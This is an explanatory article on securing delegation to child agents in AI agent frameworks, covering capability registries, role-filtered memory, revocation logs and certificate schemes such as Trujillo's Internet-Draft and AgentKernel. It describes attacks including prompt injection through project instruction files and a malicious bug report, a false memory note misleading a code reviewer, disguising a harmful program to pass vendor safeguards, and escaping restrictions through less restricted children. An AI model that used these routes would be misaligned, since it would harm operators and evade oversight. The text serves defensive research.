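*Subagent Delegation*, from Nous Research's manual for its Hermes framework, supports the entry on memory. It says that a child receives a goal and some context but none of the parent's conversation. The exception is instruction files in the project folder, which Hermes adds to every child's prompt. Anyone who can edit those files can therefore put instructions in every child's prompt without going through the parent.

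According to Nous Research, Hermes children also inherit the parent's enabled tools, except for a few such as memory and messaging. Hermes uses certain keywords to identify critical commands and asks the user to confirm them. Cai and colleagues object that this makes the user responsible for security.

They also argue that the two frameworks are safer mainly because they have fewer features. Neither framework enforces a limit on inheritance, so a developer who added session-based children could also introduce the weaknesses that the frameworks now lack.

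The attacks worked on all five additional models, which came from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. The researchers don't report how many attempts they made with each. They conclude that switching models doesn't meaningfully improve security. This is convincing for the copying, which the framework does before the child's model has read anything, but less so for what the child does next. The researchers disguised their harmful program to get past the model vendor's safeguards, so those safeguards must have been some obstacle.

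### A registry of permitted tools

The researchers' main proposal is an Agent Capability Registry, a central record of what each child may do. It would work as follows:

1. When a parent spawns a child, it registers the child's role and the tools and powers that go with it.
2. The framework doesn't let the parent grant anything that the parent lacks.
3. The framework locks the entry, so nobody can change it while the child exists.
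4. Whenever the child tries to use a tool or stop another agent, the framework checks the entry and refuses anything it doesn't permit.

With this registry, the child in the tool test couldn't have run the disguised program, whatever its instructions said. The researchers state as a theorem, without a written proof, that no child can use a tool not listed in its registry entry. The theorem assumes that the framework enforces the registry on every tool call, but in March OpenClaw's developers failed to enforce their sandbox rule on every route. Cai and colleagues describe how each defence would have stopped their attacks, but they don't report building any of the defences.

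The study assumes the parent may be compromised, but it lets the parent choose the child's role. A compromised parent could give a joke-teller the most powerful role it can grant. The operator could limit which roles each parent may create, much as OpenClaw's allowlist limits which agents a parent may name.

Locking the entry also conflicts with the rule that lets a child stop only agents it created. The registry lists those agents individually, and a new child hasn't created any. If the framework never changes the entry, the child can't stop any agents it creates later. A framework could avoid this by recording a general permission to stop children and checking the tree at each request.

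A fixed entry is inconvenient when a task changes. If the code reviewer later needs to run tests, the parent has to spawn another child with a different role. If the parent can't run tests either, someone else has to give permission. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends getting a new grant from an independent authority instead of treating the permission as inherited from the parent.

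The registry also can't prevent a child from misusing a permitted tool. A contaminated code reviewer can still approve a bad change and, if it can send messages, send the code to an outsider. *DelegateGuard* (2026) would reduce the second risk by checking more than the list of tools: a child's purpose, the kinds of data it handles, its operations and the destinations it can send to must also fall within the parent's. In one example, an agent that summarises a confidential contract creates a child to format the summary. The system accepts a child that can reply only to the user and refuses one that could also send data to an outside web address. The rule wouldn't stop the bad approval, because the reviewer is supposed to send its review to the parent.

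*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which deals with data shared between organisations, cautions that capping a child's permissions limits what the child can obtain from the system but not what it can learn from its parent. A reviewer agent without access to customer records can still see them if the parent includes them in the task.

### Filtering memory by role

To control what a child learns, Cai and colleagues propose dividing the parent's memory into labelled segments. Their example labels are "public", "task-local" and "privileged". When the parent spawns a child, the framework passes on only the segments that the child's role is cleared to read:

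m(b) = the segments of m(a) whose labels are within the clearance of ρ(b)

The keyword rule would have had a task-local label tied to the main agent's session, so the joke-teller wouldn't have inherited it. This works only if the labels are right when the agent saves each segment, and the researchers leave accurate labelling to future work. Accurate labelling is hard because a single summary can combine an engineer's instructions with a stranger's bug report. If a model assigns the labels, a prompt injection might also influence them.

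Even perfect labels of this kind might not stop the false note about the payments folder, because they rank how sensitive a segment is, not how far the operator trusts its author. A bug report from a member of the public contains no secrets, so it would correctly be labeled "public", and every child could inherit it. The filter would need a second label for origin. The framework could then keep strangers' text away from a child that can merge code, or pass it on marked as unverified.

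### A log of revoked content

The third defence deals with outdated context. The framework keeps a log that the parent and all its children can read, and to which it can only add entries. When someone removes or changes a segment of memory, the log records which segment it was and when. Before a child acts on an item *c* that it inherited at t₀, it checks the log:

*c* is valid if the log contains no entry revoking *c*'s segment after t₀

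In the payments example, the engineer's deletion at step 3 would add such an entry, and the reviewer would find it before relying on the note. But the formula covers only revocations, and the researchers' fix for the shared-file test depends on an update entry. A working version would have to treat both kinds of entry as reasons to check again.

A log helps only after somebody has noticed the bad content. It also tracks segments of text, so if the reviewer had already restated the false claim in its own words, in a file or in the grandchild's task, the new text might not carry the original segment's identifier. The framework would need to record which segments each new piece of text drew on, and even then it couldn't undo a merge that had already happened.

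A contaminated child might skip the check or misread the result if the framework leaves the decision to the child's model. Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the framework itself checks the log whenever an agent tries to save a result, and refuses results based on outdated content. They also describe the parent as controlling the log, which is risky if the parent is compromised, because it could revoke a legitimate safety instruction.

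A child that has lost its connection can't read new log entries. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends a maximum delay for revocations and short-lived permissions for high-risk actions, with an online check before each use. If a reviewer's permission to post reviews lasted ten minutes and the framework checked the log before renewing it, the reviewer could act on a revoked note for at most ten minutes.

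An operator who knows that a parent was contaminated may want to act before its children consult a log. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes that a security event at a parent should restrict what its descendants can do in the affected workflow, and that an event at a child should trigger a review of the parent's dependent work. The second rule would help at step 5, when the reviewer's false finding reaches the parent.

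Stopping all the descendants is simpler, but their unfinished work is lost. In OpenClaw, stopping a session also stops its children and their children. Other harnesses may be less dependable, since *Ring-0 by Default* found that none of the coding agents it tested could reliably stop a task by its ID. The operator would also have to check any files the children had changed, including the instruction files that the next agents will load.

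## Two proposals for certifying a child agent at creation

When a child agent asks a company's billing service for last month's invoices, the service usually can't tell which agent created the child, what definition it was created from, or whether the parent was entitled to pass on access to invoices. The parent's framework may record all this, but outside services don't see that record. A signed agent card wouldn't help, because it identifies a key rather than the parent.

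Two proposals from August and September 2026 would give every child agent a certificate when it is created. A certificate is a signed document that ties a cryptographic key to a named holder. The billing service could check the child's certificate before answering, much as a browser checks a website's.

### An Internet-Draft on agent provenance

*Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) starts from On-Behalf-Of, a Microsoft feature that solves part of the problem. It lets an application get a token for calling a second service on behalf of the signed-in user. Microsoft's servers check each step, so no application has to rely on another's unverified claims. This works less well for child agents, which parents create without notice and which may exist for only a few minutes. The servers also have no registry of agent definitions to check against.

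The document is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. This one expires on 1 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

Trujillo proposes a registry of agent templates. A template describes a kind of agent: who owns it, which operations and data it may use, which other templates it may spawn, how many children it may have at once, and how long it may live. Whoever writes the template sends it to a certificate authority, which checks its form and its owner's identity, then signs it. Each agent that a parent creates from the template gets its own certificate.

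In the draft's example, a main agent may read and write data for one hour and spawn up to five children from a template for readers. A reader may only read, and its certificate lasts 15 minutes. When the reader calls a service, the service follows the chain from the reader's certificate through the main agent's to the certificate authority. It also checks that the reader's permissions are within bounds.

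The example seems to contradict another part of the draft. It names the main agent as the issuer of the reader's certificate, but Trujillo forbids agents from issuing certificates because they could then create children without any of the required checks. Presumably the certificate authority issues the certificate and lists the main agent as the parent.

A larger gap is that none of the template's ten required fields contains the agent's instructions, its model or a hash of its code. The certificate can therefore be traced to a registered template, but not to the child's instructions. If someone rewrote the reader's prompt, the chain would apparently still pass every check.

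### Four checks before a spawn

Before a child can start, the request has to pass four checks in this order:

1. The parent's certificate lists the child's template among those it may spawn.
2. A live lookup confirms that the template is still in the registry, that the certificate authority signed it, that an authorised party owns it, and that nobody has revoked it.
3. The parent itself holds every permission it requests for the child.
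4. The parent has fewer children than its limit.

If any check fails, the system refuses the spawn and logs the reason. The first two checks make up for each other's weaknesses. The list in the parent's certificate may include a template that someone has revoked since the parent started, while the lookup alone would let any agent request any registered template.

A template that is unregistered or signed only by its own author fails the second check. Claude Code would load a plugin's agent with fewer powers, but the draft has no option to do this. An operator who wants to use a stranger's agent can still register its definition as their own template, much as a Claude Code user can copy a plugin's agent into a personal folder. This works because the authority checks a template's form and owner, not whether the agent is harmless.

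The draft also requires systems to fail closed, with no reduced mode when the registry is offline. If the registry failed, no new agents could be created, and services would reject existing agents at their next check. A company that adopted the draft would need a registry at least as reliable as the services that depend on it.

Developers could easily overlook the third check. Ordinary certificate software tests whether a certificate is genuine but doesn't compare a child's permissions with its parent's, so it would accept a reader whose template listed far more access than the main agent had. Trujillo therefore warns that services have to evaluate permissions separately every time.

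### Changing what an agent may do

Any change to a template requires certifying it again from scratch, which would be slow for everyday adjustments. The draft therefore puts day-to-day permissions in a separate policy, which the owner can change more quickly. A policy can grant only permissions and child templates that the agent's template already allows.

Each policy needs two signatures, one from the owner to show a right to change it and one from a separate policy authority after automated checks. This prevents a dishonest authority from changing a policy without the owner's key and a dishonest owner from skipping the checks. But neither signature proves that the policy stays within the template, so every service has to test that itself.

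In the previous version of the draft, the signatures didn't have to cover the policy's version number, so someone without any key could have passed off an old, perhaps more permissive, policy as the current one. Trujillo found this flaw by building a new implementation of the draft and attacking it. The draft lists three implementations as independent, but all three are in the same GitHub account, and only one follows the August text.

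### Using another organisation's template

Suppose the software company wants to spawn a code reviewer from a template that a vendor owns. Under the draft, the vendor must first issue a signed grant. The grant names both organisations and the exact template, and limits the reviewer's permissions, the number of reviewers running at once and the period of use. The vendor can withdraw the grant without the company's cooperation, and services must then stop trusting the reviewers at the next check. A new version of the template needs a new grant.

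The grant records only the vendor's consent. The company's consent is in its parent agent's template, which must list the vendor's template as one the agent may spawn. Each organisation also keeps its own log, so neither depends on the other's records after an incident.

### AgentKernel: spawning as a system call

To open a file, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel decides whether to allow it. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling the creation of child agents in the same way, by adding a layer between agents and the operating system. A parent can create a child with delegated powers only by asking this layer.

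Each agent has an identity card, signed by a central registry, that caps the powers the agent may ever use. According to *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a related paper by the same group, the card also covers the developer, a hash of the code, the person who deployed the agent and the setting in which it runs. A changed program would no longer match its card, a safeguard that Trujillo's templates don't guarantee. A changed prompt would be noticed only if the developer packages the prompt with the code.

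When a parent asks for a child, the kernel applies four rules:

- **Powers:** The child's powers must lie within the parent's, or S(child) ⊆ S(parent), where S is an agent's set of powers.
- **Depth:** The chain of agents can't exceed a depth that the operator sets.
- **Lifetime:** The child's card expires no later than the parent's.
- **Revocation:** Revoking the parent's card also revokes the cards of all its descendants.

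These rules resemble the capability registry that Cai and colleagues proposed, but here the child can also show its card to services outside the framework.

The paper describes the first rule as requiring a "strict subset", which would mean that a child always has fewer powers than its parent, but the rule's formal statement allows equal powers. Trujillo's draft once had a similar ambiguity and now explicitly permits equality, because a child sometimes needs all of its parent's powers.

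AgentKernel's guarantees hold only if agents must go through the kernel to reach models, tools and stored data. If an engineer leaves a GitHub token where an agent can read it, the agent can use GitHub without the kernel's approval.

Zou and colleagues report no tests of AgentKernel and leave speed measurements, trial attacks and machine-checked proofs to later work, so evidence about overhead and reliability has to come from similar schemes. *AIP* (2026) describes a token that records each step of a delegation. The scheme rejected all 600 attacks in a test, and its checks added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time, in a working multi-agent system.

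Each extra level in a chain added about 14 milliseconds to a check in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026), and checks at depth three averaged under 80 milliseconds. If that trend continued to OpenClaw's limit of five levels, a check would take roughly a tenth of a second. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for chains of ordinary length.

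### A request that fails and one that passes

Suppose a parent can read files, write files and use the web, and its card expires in 60 minutes. It asks for a child that can read files and run shell commands for 90 minutes. The request breaks two rules:

- {read, shell} ⊄ {read, write, web}, because the parent has no shell access.
- 90 > 60, so the child would outlive its parent.

The table shows what happens to this request and three others. In all four cases, the child's template is registered, the parent is allowed to spawn the child, and the template allows the requested powers and time.

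| Request | AgentKernel | Trujillo's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Read and shell, 90 minutes | Refuses, because the parent lacks shell access | Refuses for the same reason |
| Read, 90 minutes | Limits the child to 60 minutes | Passes the four checks; a lifetime shorter than the parent's is only a recommendation |
| Read and web, 30 minutes | Passes | Passes |
| Read, 30 minutes, from a parent already at the depth limit | Refuses | Passes, because the draft sets no depth limit |

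AgentKernel caps a child's lifetime, so a request for too much time most likely results in an earlier expiry date rather than a refusal. But a request for a power that the parent lacks stops the spawn. If that power is shell access, for example, the parent could then drop it from the request or pass the job to someone who has it.

The subset rule allows the request for reading and web access because the parent already has both powers, but the request isn't necessarily safe. The child, like the parent, could read private code and send it to an outsider.

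### Why narrowing holds over many steps

With AgentKernel's rule, each agent's powers lie within those of the agent above it, so the last child's powers must also lie within the first parent's. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, reach the same result by a slightly different route. When one agent calls another, their system keeps only the tools that both agents' settings allow. For a chain of agents v₀, v₁, …, vₖ with tool sets T, the tools available at the end are:

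T(chain) = T(v₀) ∩ T(v₁) ∩ … ∩ T(vₖ)

Suppose the same parent, with read, write and web access, calls a child set up for reading and shell commands. Only reading is on both lists, so the child can only read. If that child calls a third agent set up for reading and web access, the third agent can also only read, even though the first parent has web access. However long the chain gets, each new agent can use only tools that its caller can also use.

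Other limits combine in a similar way. The strictest security level in the chain applies to the whole chain, and if any agent needs human approval for an action, so does every agent after it. The researchers also prove that the combined policy is no stricter than the individual policies require.

Budgets need an extra rule because a parent can start several children at once. If the only rule is that no child may have a larger budget than its parent, a parent with $10 left could start five children with $10 each, and together they could spend $50. Tripathi and colleagues therefore require that the children's budgets and whatever the parent keeps total no more than the parent had left. *L3M* (2026), which describes a program for running agents that can extend themselves, uses a similar rule. A parent lends its children part of its own budget, and the program rejects any loan larger than what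 remains.

*L3M* also covers permissions that change after a spawn. The program checks a new permission against the agent that issued it rather than the direct parent, because the issuer may be another agent, such as the grandparent.

Tripathi and colleagues tested their rules on 612 recorded runs containing 842 unsafe actions and 1,094 safe ones. The table compares the results with those of a simpler system that used roles and tool allowlists.

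| Result | Roles and allowlists | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions it blocked, restricted or sent for approval | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Safe actions it interfered with | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Delegations that weakened the security level | 31 of 188 | 0 of 188 |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Typical time for each check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The new rules also stopped all 104 attempts to escape a restriction by passing a request through a less restricted child. This is good evidence for the narrowing rule, although the researchers chose the test cases and judged success by their own rules. They say the 44 unsafe actions that got through resulted from wrong or missing information, such as a mislabelled document or an incomplete tool description. Their proofs apply only when the system has the right information about each action.

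### Agents derived from two others

Some designs also build a new agent from parts of two existing ones. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes that such an agent should start with no more than the powers that both parents have and the owner has approved:

P(child) ⊆ P(first parent) ∩ P(second parent) ∩ P(owner approved)

Suppose the software company combines a reviewer that can read code and post reviews with a release agent that can read code and merge changes. If the new agent inherited all of both parents' powers, it could approve a change and then merge it without involving any other agent. Under Yang's rule, it can only read code, and only if the owner has approved that. The company would have to grant any other powers separately, which is less convenient.

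The new agent also gets its own keys and stays in quarantine until someone activates it. It doesn't inherit its parents' credentials or private memories, but it may inherit prompts and skills that have passed verification, so a harmful instruction that verification missed could still reach it. Yang's paper doesn't include an implementation.

### Revoking a whole tree

Suppose the software company learns that a parent agent has followed instructions in a malicious bug report. The parent has already spawned a code reviewer, which has spawned a child of its own. Under AgentKernel, the company can revoke the parent's card, which also invalidates both descendants' cards. The company doesn't need a list of the descendants, so this works even if nobody knew about the reviewer's child.

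Trujillo's draft relies mainly on revoking templates. If the company revokes the reviewer template, services must stop trusting every reviewer made from it, whichever parent created it. This is right if the template is unsafe, but too broad if only one parent is compromised. The company can also revoke that parent's certificate. The draft doesn't specify what then happens to the parent's children, although a service that checks the whole chain should refuse them.

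For less urgent problems, a company can disable a template. No parent can then use it for a new child, but existing agents can keep working until their certificates expire. Disabling a template is reversible, unlike deleting it, so Trujillo recommends doing it first.

Even AgentKernel's revocation takes effect only when a service next checks the card. The lifetime rule limits this delay, because the reviewer's card can't outlast the parent's.

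Revoking a tree can also affect agents that have done nothing wrong. In the group's related paper, Zou and colleagues describe replacing an agent's key by revoking its old card and issuing a new one. Since revocation extends to all descendants, routine key replacement would apparently cut off all of the agent's running children. An operator could avoid this by waiting for the children to finish first.

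### Who runs the certifying authority

A company can run the authority for its own internal use. Its services can then read from the certificates what its administrators decided. Another company first has to decide whether its services should trust that authority.

Trujillo lets two organisations share one authority, accept each other's authorities, or use a public one. *InterSAGE* allows a central registry, a group of cooperating registries, or a shared ledger. AgentKernel still has no solution for how separate registries would recognise one another.

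A public authority would also have to decide whom to accept. If it accepted anyone with an email address, its signature would prove little more than ClawHub's rule about week-old accounts did. Stricter checks would make the signature better evidence of origin but could shut out small developers.

An honest authority also can't correct an initial grant that is too broad. If an administrator gives the main agent every power, the subset rule lets that agent pass every power to its children. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out who should write these limits or how.

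### What a stolen key permits

The damage from a stolen key depends on whose key it is. The table follows Trujillo's draft.

| Stolen key | What a thief could do | What still limits the thief |
|---|---|---|
| A child agent's | Act as that child | The child's permissions and expiry date |
| A policy owner's | Give an agent more of the powers that its template allows | The automated checks and the template |
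| The owner's and the policy authority's | Make such changes without the automated checks | The template |
| The certificate authority's | Create certificates for agents that nobody approved | Very little; the organisation has to replace every certificate |

Despite the two signatures, a thief with only the owner's key could probably give an agent everything its template allows. The policy authority signs any change that passes the automated checks, which mainly test whether the change stays within the template. Tight templates limit the damage a thief can do, but they require more frequent certification.

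AgentKernel has the same weak point at the top, the registry's signing key. Zou and colleagues call its theft catastrophic because the thief could forge any agent's card. For future work, they suggest requiring several parties to sign each card together, or publishing every card in a log so that others can spot a forgery.

An agent's own key is better protected, because the kernel holds it and the agent can only request signatures. *InterSAGE* describes three levels of storage: a protected file, the operating system's keychain, and a sealed area of the processor. But an attacker who controls an agent through prompt injection doesn't need to steal its key, because the kernel will still sign the agent's permitted requests.

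### Why a certified child can still be misled

A certificate wouldn't have stopped the false note about the payments folder. A code reviewer with a registered template and a valid certificate could still rely on the note and approve an unsafe change. The reviewer would pass every check, because its certificate allows it to post reviews.

Narrowing wouldn't help either, because it limits only the powers a parent passes down, while the review goes back to a parent that can merge the change. Trujillo explicitly leaves agents' behaviour out of the draft.

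AgentKernel tries to deal with misleading content by labeling text by origin, filtering it before the model reads it, and keeping the labels when an agent saves something to memory. The parent could see from the labels that the review relies on a stranger's bug report. But Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the filters can miss attacks, and that an attacker may be able to write text that makes trusted and untrusted sources hard to tell apart.

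AgentKernel could even make the false review more persuasive, because it gives messages from agents with valid cards more initial trust than messages from unverified sources. The reviewer's card is valid, so its review would get that extra trust even though a stranger's claim shaped it. It would be safer to base the initial trust on what the reviewer has read as well as on who it is.
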